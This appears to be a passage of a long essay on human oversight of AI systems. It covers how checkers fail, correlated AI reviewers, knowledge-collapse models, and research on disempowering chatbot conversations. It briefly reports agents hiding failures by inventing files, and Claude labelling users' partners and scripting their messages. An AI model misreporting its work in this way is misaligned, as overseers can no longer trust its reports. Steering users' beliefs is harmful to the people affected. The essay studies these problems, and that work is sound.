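How much a supervisor can achieve also depends on the task. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. Mathematicians have a similar advantage when a program such as Lean checks a formal proof, although somebody still has to make sure the proof is of the right theorem.

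A test suite, a set of automatic checks on a computer program, is also quick to run. A payroll program might pass 300 tests in a few seconds. But each test covers only a case that somebody thought of, and the program may still underpay an employee who changes contract mid-month. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. When the same AI system writes both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding.

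A policy forecast is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system predicts that a new bus network will cut car journeys in a city by 12% within eight years. Officials could check its arithmetic and sources in an afternoon. To check the prediction itself, they would have to wait eight years or commission a second forecast, which might cost as much as the first and rest on the same assumptions. Even after eight years, they might not be able to tell how much the network had affected car journeys, because fuel prices and working habits would have changed too. The system's record on short-term forecasts would help, but less if the new network were unlike anything the city had tried.

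Long plans are hard to get right because small risks of error build up. If each step in a 200-step plan independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the plan has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes (0.995²⁰⁰). A reviewer who reads the steps one at a time may approve them all without noticing that step 140 needs a permit that step 12 wrongly assumed the city already had.

Whether handing over a task saves time depends on how long the result takes to check. Say an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report, and an AI system can draft one almost instantly but gets one in ten so badly wrong that she has to write the report herself. If checking a draft takes 20 minutes, she spends 26 minutes per report on average. If it takes 55 minutes, she spends 61, which is longer than writing every report herself. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which something similar happened. Performance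 was worse with a computer's help because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

If the analyst's employer has cut her hours because AI is supposed to save time, she can only keep up by checking less. Much of the apparent time saving on tasks like hers may therefore come from skipping checks. People sometimes skip even easy checks. Anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two prices, yet Shaw and Nave's participants still accepted wrong answers to questions of that kind.

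### Machines that check machines

If people are poor at watching for rare errors, other machines could do it. Bainbridge thought machines had to, at least for sounding the alarm. A machine doesn't get bored, and it can check far more than people can. Anthropic's monitoring system made at least a billion decisions in August 2026. At ten seconds per decision, the same work would have occupied more than 17,000 people full time for the month.

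Machine checking partly worked even on Air France 447. The aircraft's computers detected the faulty speed readings almost at once, so the autopilot disconnected. They then gave the pilots a series of messages about the consequences without telling them the cause.

A second checker helps less if it misses the same faults as the first, as with the safety reviewers who all relied on one AI system. If a program has 1,000 faults and two AI reviewers each miss 10% of them, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all the faults get past both. But if it misses four-fifths of what the first missed, 80 faults, or 8%, get past both, and the second reviewer catches only 20 that the first missed.

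The people running the reviewers could easily fail to notice. In the second case, both reviewers find 880 of the same faults and each finds 20 that the other missed, so together they find 920. Teams often estimate how many faults remain by comparing the two lists. The second reviewer found 880 of the 900 faults on the first one's list, which suggests that it finds about 98% of all faults. Since it found 900 altogether, the estimated total is about 920. The team would conclude that it had found nearly every fault, when 80 remained. The method works only if the reviewers are independent, and when they are not, their close agreement is falsely reassuring.

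Engineers have long known that backups can fail together. The Airbus had three sources of airspeed information so that one could fail safely, but the same ice affected several probes at once. Two AI reviewers may share blind spots because they learned from similar data, or because one is a copy of the other. They may also both depend on the agent's account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, sometimes by inventing files. A checker would be more likely to catch this if it compared the agent's summary with the raw record of its actions than if it read only the summary.

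Some checkers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* of September 2026 reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

A second checker is more useful if it works differently from the first. Testing code by running it, or checking a proof in Lean, doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing. Nobody has a comparable checker for a policy forecast or a long plan.

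Somebody still has to check whether the checkers work, and people can do this by examining a sample. Anthropic's staff review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its software flags each week. If they picked the 50 at random, and one flagged transcript in 1,000 contained a certain serious problem, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing an example each week. They would wait around 20 weeks on average, although the software would flag about 100 examples every week. In practice, software also chooses the 50. This should shorten the wait if it recognises serious problems well, but staff might never see a kind of problem that it consistently ranks as unimportant.

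## How many people must keep learning for shared knowledge to survive?

People who check a machine's work need some knowledge that did not come from the machine. Most of it comes from general knowledge, which a community builds up and shares. A nurse who questions an odd dose, for example, relies on pharmacology that other people worked out and published. Anyone can use this knowledge without adding to it, so each person can sensibly leave the contributing to others, but if enough people do, the shared knowledge shrinks. Anthropologists and economists have built formal models of this problem that let researchers calculate how many contributors a society needs under different assumptions.

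### Skills that too few people practise

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a population can lose a skill even though everyone in each generation tries to learn it from the most skilled person, such as the best net-maker. Most learners fall short because they misremember steps or can't see which ones matter. Occasionally a learner does better than the person they copied, by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that learner instead. This is more likely when more people try to learn the skill.

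Henrich describes the copies with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good copies. The average skill changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N), where α is the most common shortfall, β measures how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. It takes 84 learners to stop a decline in a simple skill where α is five times β, and 616 for a harder skill where α is seven times β. A population that shrank from 1,000 to 200 would keep the simple skill and slowly lose the harder one.

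Henrich's example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last few thousand years. Henrich argues that isolation left fewer people learning from one another, so simple skills survived or even improved while complex ones decayed.

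Archaeologists dispute this. Fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian record about 3,800 years ago, and most Australian archaeologists accept that people stopped fishing. But the bones may have come from the guts of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich points out that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his model doesn't depend on fishing. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the Tasmanians' tools may simply have been adequate for their needs, and Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). Other critics doubt that population size explains such changes anywhere in the archaeological record.

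The mechanism is more convincing than the example. It also doesn't require the population to shrink, because N is only the number of people who practise the skill, and AI could reduce that number in a country that is still growing. But modern learners have textbooks and videos, which help them copy a skill more accurately, so it may survive with far fewer practitioners than Henrich's net-makers needed. These aids help least with skills that are hard to write down or film.

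### Copying that leaves nobody better off

Even perfectly copied knowledge can stop being useful if the world changes. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed this with a model of an invented species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which behaviour suits the current environment, which takes time and exposes them to danger. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which in the simplest version of the model takes no time and involves no danger.

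While copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy someone who recently checked the environment. They get fairly fresh information without checking for themselves and do better than the learners, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when copiers do only as well as learners.

The first individuals to copy gain an advantage, but it disappears as others follow them. A learner does equally well whatever the others do, so once copiers do only as well as learners, the whole population does no better than it did before anyone copied. This is called Rogers' paradox.

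Rogers concluded that if human culture benefits people, it must do so through some feature his model left out. That feature might be that people improve on what they copy, as Henrich's best net-makers did, or that they can check a copy before relying on it.

### When people copy from an AI

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, applies Rogers' reasoning to people who can ask a language model instead of finding something out themselves. It assumes that each fact changes with probability u between AI releases. People who find a fact out themselves are always right but incur a cost c, measured as a share of what a right answer is worth. People who ask the AI incur almost no cost but are right only as often as the AI is. Everyone then writes down what they believe, developers train the next AI on that text, and people switch to whichever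 method leaves them better off.

Finding something out for yourself has a payoff of 1 − c, where c is the effort it takes, so people stop switching between finding out and asking the AI only when the AI's accuracy is also 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the AI ends up right 70% of the time and the average payoff is 0.70, the same as before the AI existed. The share of fresh human knowledge in the training text is then u(1 − c)/(c(1 − u)), where u is the chance that the world changes in each period. If u is 0.05, that share is about 12%. Rogers' model has the same formula for the share of snerdwumps, its imaginary creatures, that learn for themselves when copying takes no effort.

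This 12% is the share that remains after everyone has followed their own interest, not a safe minimum. At that share, the AI is wrong 30% of the time. Le's equations imply that about 47% of the text would have to be fresh to keep the AI 90% accurate.

If the AI writes none of the training text, the average payoff is highest, at about 0.81, when roughly 38% of people find things out for themselves. But each of them gets 0.70, while people who ask the AI get 0.88. Anyone who switches to asking therefore gains 0.18 without noticeably harming the AI. If people keep switching for this reason, the average falls back to 0.70, even though nobody is lazy or misinformed.

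The fresh share also depends heavily on how fast the world changes. If a fifth of the facts changed between releases, 58% of the text would have to be fresh to keep the AI 70% accurate. Developers may also train the AI on text it wrote. If half the text came from the AI, about 25% of people would have to find things out to keep the fresh share at 12%. Le also adds Henrich's problem. If the world stayed the same but the AI lost 5% of facts each time it copied them, the fresh share would still settle at about 10%.

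The strict paradox holds only if everyone has the same cost of finding out. When Le spread costs evenly between 0 and 0.6 and had the AI write 30% of the text, the AI's accuracy settled at 0.81 and the average payoff rose to 0.84. People who found learning hard gained from the AI, and those who kept learning were no better or worse off. In a separate variation, the AI always repeats the majority view in its training text. New facts then take longer to displace old ones, and the fresh share has to rise from 12% to 32%.

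### What cheap checking would change

Le's most hopeful result concerns people who ask the AI, check its answer, and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. If checking lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, the average payoff rises to about 0.93 and stays there. The population settles into a mixture of people who check and people who simply ask, and the checkers' corrections keep the training text accurate.

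This works only if checking is easy enough. When the AI is right 70% of the time, checking beats finding everything out only if it takes less effort than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 here. If checking takes 0.15, the average payoff would be about 0.79, and at 0.21 or more the payoff would return to 0.70. So a company that makes its AI's answers easier to check against a source may also help people who never check.

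Le tested part of this account on small language models. The training text described 2,000 invented people and the cities they lived in. Some of the people moved before each new model was trained, and each model learned partly from text written by the previous one. When 40% of the people moved each time and 30% of the text was fresh, models that also inherited the previous model's internal settings gave an outdated city for 21% of people. Comparison models trained only on fresh text gave an outdated city for at most 3%.

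That experiment supports the claim that copying makes models out of date, but it involved no human choices. Le derived the payoffs mathematically and confirmed them by simulating the same assumptions, but has not tested them on real users. Le also assumes that checking an answer always reveals any error. Real users would probably miss some errors, because Shaw and Nave's participants readily accepted a chatbot's wrong answers.

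### How good advice could drain general knowledge

Le considers only the choice between asking and finding out for oneself, but people also decide how hard to think about a problem. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) treat effort as a matter of degree in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a February working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. They also assume that AI advises each person on their own case and adds nothing to general knowledge.

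A doctor needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. In the model, information about the patient is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it. When she works through a difficult case, she learns about the patient and also produces a little general knowledge that helps other doctors. She benefits only from what she learns about the patient, so she puts in only as much effort as that patient's case justifies. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to make the effort, and other doctors lose the general knowledge she would have contributed.

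General knowledge then changes from one period to the next by this rule:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

Here X(t) is the precision of general knowledge in period t. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher X means that shared knowledge is likely to be closer to the truth. E(t) is everyone's total learning effort, and λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, for example through new diseases. Learning effort raises X, and changes in the world then lower it.

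Suppose X is 5, λE is 5 and Σ² is 0.1. In the next period X is 1/(1/(5 + 5) + 0.1) = 5, so it doesn't change. If AI permanently halved people's effort, X would fall to about 4.3 in the next period and eventually settle near 3.9. That is a real loss but far from collapse, which would require people to respond to the loss of general knowledge by making even less effort. In the model they do, because learning about one's own case is less useful to someone who understands less in general.

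Whether the spiral can reduce general knowledge to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the critical value is 4. Below 4, general knowledge always settles at a positive level, although more accurate AI lowers that level.

Above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. With moderately accurate AI, a community keeps a high level of general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Otherwise, its knowledge slides towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge slides towards zero however much the community knew at the start. Just below that accuracy, a small improvement in the AI could therefore cause knowledge to collapse in a community that had seemed stable.

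An elasticity of 4 means that if the reward for effort fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by about 34%. This is very high, since most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are below 1. Learning may be easier to give up than paid work when a machine offers the answer at once. But Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the figure, so their paper doesn't show whether any real field is in danger of collapse.

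### How accurate should the advice be?

In this model, more accurate AI advice can leave people worse off even if general knowledge doesn't collapse. Each gain in accuracy improves today's decisions by less than the last. It also reduces general knowledge, and these losses do more harm when little knowledge is left. Under a technical assumption about how much people already know about their own circumstances, long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some finite level, then falls. For some parameter values, the best accuracy may be zero.

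Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that, for very large communities, the ratio of the best accuracy to the accuracy that causes complete collapse approaches ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the elasticity of effort. They point out that the best accuracy therefore stays clear of the tipping point. But collapse is only possible when ε is above 4, and the best accuracy is then more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot it by 25% would cause complete collapse.

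They propose that a regulator "garble" the AI's advice by adding random noise. If general knowledge has run low, the regulator first suppresses personal advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild that knowledge. It then allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level. A community with plenty of general knowledge can skip the first phase. One that has lost too much would keep losing it even without AI, which would be a form of lock-in.

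The proposal looks better in the model than it would in practice, because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future. A temporary ban doesn't lower that average however long it lasts, even if patients receive worse treatment for ten years. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to agree on a limit or verify it. They think professions that already regulate advice might manage something similar on a smaller scale.

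Kallel and El Louadi prefer the model's other remedy, wider sharing of what people learn, for instance through open repositories and professional networks. In the model, wider sharing always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but it has little effect on the danger level in large communities. To double the AI accuracy it could survive, a very large community would have to roughly square the number of people who pool their knowledge, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

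### Would people really stop learning?

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that effort is elastic enough in every field to cause collapse. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licences, legal liability, reputation and the satisfaction of doing the job well. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic. Effort could be much more elastic where nobody monitors the work and people do it only for the result, so some fields might lose general knowledge while others keep it. Licences may protect less than they seem to, though, because they can't ensure that a trained doctor thinks as hard about a difficult case once an AI has suggested an answer.

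People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems and produce more general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi think this could refute the whole mechanism. Workplace studies have found that AI makes people faster, but we can't tell from that alone what they did with the spare time or whether anyone else learned from it.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all alike and live for a single period. Nobody in it has decades of experience or looks after knowledge for its own sake. Robbins compares the missing people to grandmothers, who in many societies feed and teach younger relatives. A retired engineer who maintains a public manual does something similar, and personal advice from an AI doesn't remove any of her reasons for doing it. If even a few such people kept contributing regardless of what everyone else did, general knowledge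 could not fall to zero.

Robbins is right about the mathematics, since any steady contribution keeps general knowledge above zero, but it could still settle at a very low level. The retired engineer learned her trade as a junior, so a model with several generations would also have to include never-skilling, where people never acquire a skill in the first place.

Kallel and El Louadi's other main objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They say the most vulnerable part of the model is its assumption that AI contributes nothing. AI could also help people share what they know, for example by turning a programmer's quick fix into clear documentation.

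Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period. The stock of general knowledge then cannot fall to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. In another, more accurate AI is also better at pooling what people learn, and the model's conclusions hold as long as the pooling doesn't improve too fast. They did not examine AI that discovers more as its advice improves. If the same systems get better at both advice and discovery, general knowledge could grow while people learn less. The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October make this a serious possibility, at least in mathematics. But in the model, people need general knowledge to interpret advice about their own case, and a theorem that nobody has understood may not help them do that.

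### One AI for everyone, or many local ones?

In the collapse model, wider pooling only helps, because people contribute what they have learned for themselves. Pooling is riskier when they may be repeating what an AI told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adding an AI to the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly revise their beliefs towards a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. The AI trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them.

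If the AI updates slowly enough, its developers can weight the training data so that people end up closer to the truth across a wide range of circumstances, but no such weighting works reliably if it updates too quickly. This may be because a fast AI trains on beliefs that it has only just shaped. Suppose it wrongly tells people that a local river is safe to swim in, and hundreds of them repeat this online. If it retrains the next week, it may treat their posts as hundreds of independent reports.

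They also compare one global AI with several local ones, each trained on data from a particular place or topic. The local systems improved learning in every environment studied, and replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic. People might still learn more about other topics, or prefer the convenience of one system. But the result is a reason not to assume that an AI trained on everybody's text will serve every community better than a specialised one.

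### Falling contributions to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people contribute less to general knowledge comes from programming. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions, and anyone can read the answers later. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Experienced users cut back about as much as inexperienced ones, so the site lost more than beginners' questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the decline has continued.

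Wikipedia seems to show a similar pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of their collapse model, calls the evidence from both sites "suggestive", which seems about right.

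Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and company wikis. Data from one public website can't rule this out. If so, individual programmers may have lost little skill. The public has still lost something, because a solution in a private chat doesn't help the next programmer with the same problem. It might reach her if an AI company trains on the chat, but then she needs that company's product to get it.

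Fewer contributions are also only the first step towards collapse. The collapse mechanism implies that the loss of general knowledge will eventually make people's decisions worse, and Kallel and El Louadi argue that it should make AI's advice worse too. None of the studies they collected covers the whole process. AI systems have become much better at programming while Stack Overflow has declined, but this is weak evidence against the prediction. Programming is an unusually easy field for AI to improve in without human contributions, because developers can generate practice problems and test the solutions automatically. A fairer test would be a field such as local history or social work, where AI can't easily check its answers and depends more on what people write down.

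## Who is choosing when a machine advises or decides?

People can use shared knowledge to predict what will probably happen if they act, but not to settle what they should want. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's entry on the book, he regarded deciding as a computation that somebody could in principle program, and choosing as a matter of judgement, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without turning them into numbers. He thought that AI might be possible but that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

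Weizenbaum saw how readily people credit a computer with understanding after he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist's first interview with a patient. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that he thought it solved a limited problem, but many people took it for a general solution to making computers understand language. Their reaction moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason*, according to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985). People may find the impression of understanding even harder to resist with today's chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that knowing one is talking to a program may not be enough to prevent it.

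Language models have weakened Weizenbaum's distinction as a claim about what computers can do, because they can compare unlike things in words and may give very good advice. But following that advice, however wise, is the user's choice only if she accepts it for her own reasons and could have refused it.

### Can a city hand over only the means?

One might hope that people could set the ends and leave a machine to find the means. Suppose a city of 800,000 people has 40 road deaths a year, and its council asks an AI system to reduce them. The system compares three plans, with these invented figures:

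| Plan | Deaths avoided a year | Time added to each car journey | Cost a year | Effect on liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 12 | 2 minutes | £2 million | Drivers must go slower |
| Rebuilt junctions | 9 | None | £30 million | None |
| Cameras that track every car | 14 | None | £8 million | The city records where everyone drives |

If only deaths count, the cameras are the best plan. To take anything else into account, the system needs exchange rates between deaths, money and time. Suppose it values each death avoided at £2 million. Drivers make 300,000 journeys a day, so the lower limit would add about 3.65 million hours a year to their travel. Rebuilding the junctions would avoid that delay, but it would cost £28 million more than the lower limit and prevent three fewer deaths, a disadvantage of £34 million in all. The lower limit is therefore the better of the two plans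 if an hour of a driver's time is worth £9, but the junctions are better if it is worth £10. The council asked only for fewer deaths, and may never notice that a difference of £1 an hour determined which plan it got.

The cameras are the best of the three plans unless the calculation also puts a value on privacy. They cost £22 million less than the junctions and prevent five more deaths. A council that values drivers' time at £10 an hour should therefore reject the cameras only if freedom from tracking is worth more than £32 million a year, or £40 per resident. The council can't get that figure from traffic data. In Weizenbaum's terms, setting the figure is choosing, and working out the best plan from it is deciding. If the designers leave privacy out of the calculation, they are in effect valuing it at zero.

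Human traffic engineers also build hidden assumptions into their models. An AI system could even make the council's choice clearer by showing which plan ranks first at each price, if somebody asks it to.

Even if the council set every price itself, handing over the choice of means could still affect its ends. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the philosopher John Dewey argued that people can't sensibly value an end apart from the means of reaching it. He illustrated this with a comic story by Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want pork. People discover what they want by working through the means. A councillor might not realise until she studies the junction plans that she cares most about children being able to walk to school. The means can also change what later councils want. Once the cameras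 are up, the police may ask for the records, and residents may get used to being tracked.

### Good decisions that people cannot contest

Suppose the city installs the cameras, deaths fall, and a driver receives an automatic fine that nobody can explain to her. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that a system like this may produce good results and still lack legitimacy, the property that gives public bodies the right to coerce people. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He regards the word as neutral and doesn't mean that machines have seized power.

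Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. Someone who judges procedures only by their results would reject this requirement. Danaher replies that such a person might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. But someone who cared only about procedure might have to approve of a disastrous decision because everyone had a say in it. Danaher therefore judges decisions by both their results and their procedure, and accepts that the two sometimes conflict.

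He illustrates the danger with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each new item to any shelf with room. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that governments will reach a similar position gradually, by adopting systems that are each easy to justify.

It isn't obvious how much people need to understand. Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though not every technical detail, rather than just know that it does so. This seems right for the driver, who needs to know what evidence the city used and what would have changed the result. But she may not need to work this out alone, since many people can't contest an ordinary tax bill without an accountant.

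Danaher objects that relying on experts to review algorithms would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts. He accepts that people already depend on experts, but sees this as a compromise we should overcome if we can. He may be too pessimistic. If the driver can hire an expert to challenge the city's expert in court, she has a real way to contest the fine. The objection is stronger when no expert can give the reasons. Danaher lists three obstacles to giving them: secrecy laws, machine-learning systems whose outputs even their programmers can't explain, and layers of interacting programs.

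He doesn't want governments to dismantle these systems, which could help understaffed tax offices find evasion. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from biased officials, although programmers can build in their own biases. In his later chapter *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, he argues that algorithmic government can both free and enslave people.

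### Losing practice at moral judgement

People who can contest a decision still need the moral judgement to know when they should. In a 2015 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to morality. She argues that people acquire moral skills by repeatedly facing situations that call for them. If technology removes those situations, people may lose the skills or never develop them. Her examples include social robots and automated weapons, which could give soldiers less practice in judging when to use force.

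Vallor also thought that technology could strengthen moral skills, and she called its effect on character ambiguous. Her argument is philosophical, and she didn't measure any loss of skill. A councillor who accepts every traffic plan she receives will still face moral decisions at home and at work, which may be practice enough. The danger is greater if she takes those decisions to a machine as well.

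### What people ask Claude to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people do something like this in conversations with Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. Deferring to someone doesn't count in itself, and losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. Losing moral skills would therefore seem to count.

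A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings in a test were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, gives these approximate rates:

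| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These problems are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would amount to about 76,000 conversations. Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some conversations about relationships, Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

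Claude seldom overrode anyone's wishes. Users asked what they should do, or whether they were in the wrong, and mostly accepted the answer. Some regretted it later, making comments such as "it wasn't me" after sending messages that Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

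The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort values or actions. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having actually made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values. It stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them. A developer who relied on ratings might therefore learn about messages that people regretted sending, but not about false beliefs that people still held.

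The high ratings don't prove that people enjoy giving up their judgement. Someone who asks whether to leave a violent partner may want a direct answer, and "you must leave" may be good advice that she had already half accepted. Researchers reading a transcript can't always distinguish her from someone who lets Claude make all her decisions. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

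Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues bears on Mitchell and colleagues' fear that training on people's approval makes models harder to supervise. They used one Claude model to write 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and another to produce 32 answers to each. They then selected among the answers using a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. So optimising for this preference model probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it either.

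### Do people end up thinking alike?

If millions of people consult the same few models, they may start to write and think alike. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested this for writing in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI system that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more similar, mainly because the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The experiment was brief, so it doesn't show whether people kept the new style when they later wrote without the suggestions.

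Suggestions can change opinions too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey also shifted towards it. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 1,800 people in which talking to language models substantially shifted opinions on public events and voting.

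Persuasion makes people more alike only if it moves them towards the same view. In the Claude conversations, Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected, which would tend to make people's views diverge. People might come to write in the same style while each grows more certain of a different theory. The experiments are too short to show which effect would be larger across a society.

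### The case for deferring

But if an AI system does judge better than people, there is an argument for giving it authority. The political philosopher David Estlund set out the argument for rule by the human experts who know best, though he rejects it, and Danaher adapts it to algorithms. The argument is that some public decisions are better than others, whoever makes them, and if some group is better at telling which, giving it authority should lead to better decisions. A good enough AI system could take the experts' place, and Danaher notes that algorithms already predict better than experts in some fields.

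Suppose that doctors decide which patients to admit to intensive care, and 900 in every 1,000 patients survive. If an AI system made the decisions, 930 would. Insisting that doctors decide then means that 30 more patients in every 1,000 die. Allowing doctors to overrule the system doesn't help if most of the decisions they overrule are right. Danaher cites evidence of this from chess, where top players who teamed up with a computer could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess it.

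The argument is especially strong for public decisions. A woman who refuses good medical advice mainly risks her own life, but councillors who insist on their own traffic plan risk other people's lives, and their satisfaction at having chosen for themselves does not help a bereaved family. Deferring can also be a free choice. A patient who picks a good surgeon and then follows the surgeon's instructions is still running her own life.

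### How would anyone know that it judges better?

The hospital can count survivors, but small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose following an AI system would cut our city's road deaths from 40 a year to 38. The yearly number typically varies by about six in either direction by chance. If we compared our city with a similar one that didn't follow the system, it would take about 78 years for the expected difference in total deaths to reach twice its typical random variation. A cut from 40 to 28 would take about two years. With 78 such pairs of cities, one year would be enough to detect the smaller cut, but half the cities would have to ignore the system's advice during that year.

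Counting road deaths cannot show whether a system gave privacy the right weight. The system could predict those deaths perfectly and still misjudge what a city should give up to prevent them. Some value judgements may be better than others, as most people would now say of the judgement that slavery is wrong, and an AI might reason about values more consistently than we do. But people would need some moral judgement of their own to recognise that the AI's judgement was better.

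### Does having chosen matter in itself?

Many people would still want to choose their own spouse even if a machine could choose better. Sharma and colleagues hold that everyone has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if the intent is good. This view is persuasive about marriage but not about drug doses, since most patients just want the right dose.

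In politics, taking part also gives the losers a reason to accept the result. Residents who voted against the cameras can put up with them more easily if they had a fair say and can campaign to have them removed. That benefit hardly seems worth 30 deaths in every 1,000 patients. But a council could reasonably accept a few more road deaths to avoid tracking everybody, as cities already accept some deaths by allowing cars.

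### Why a society needs people who disagree

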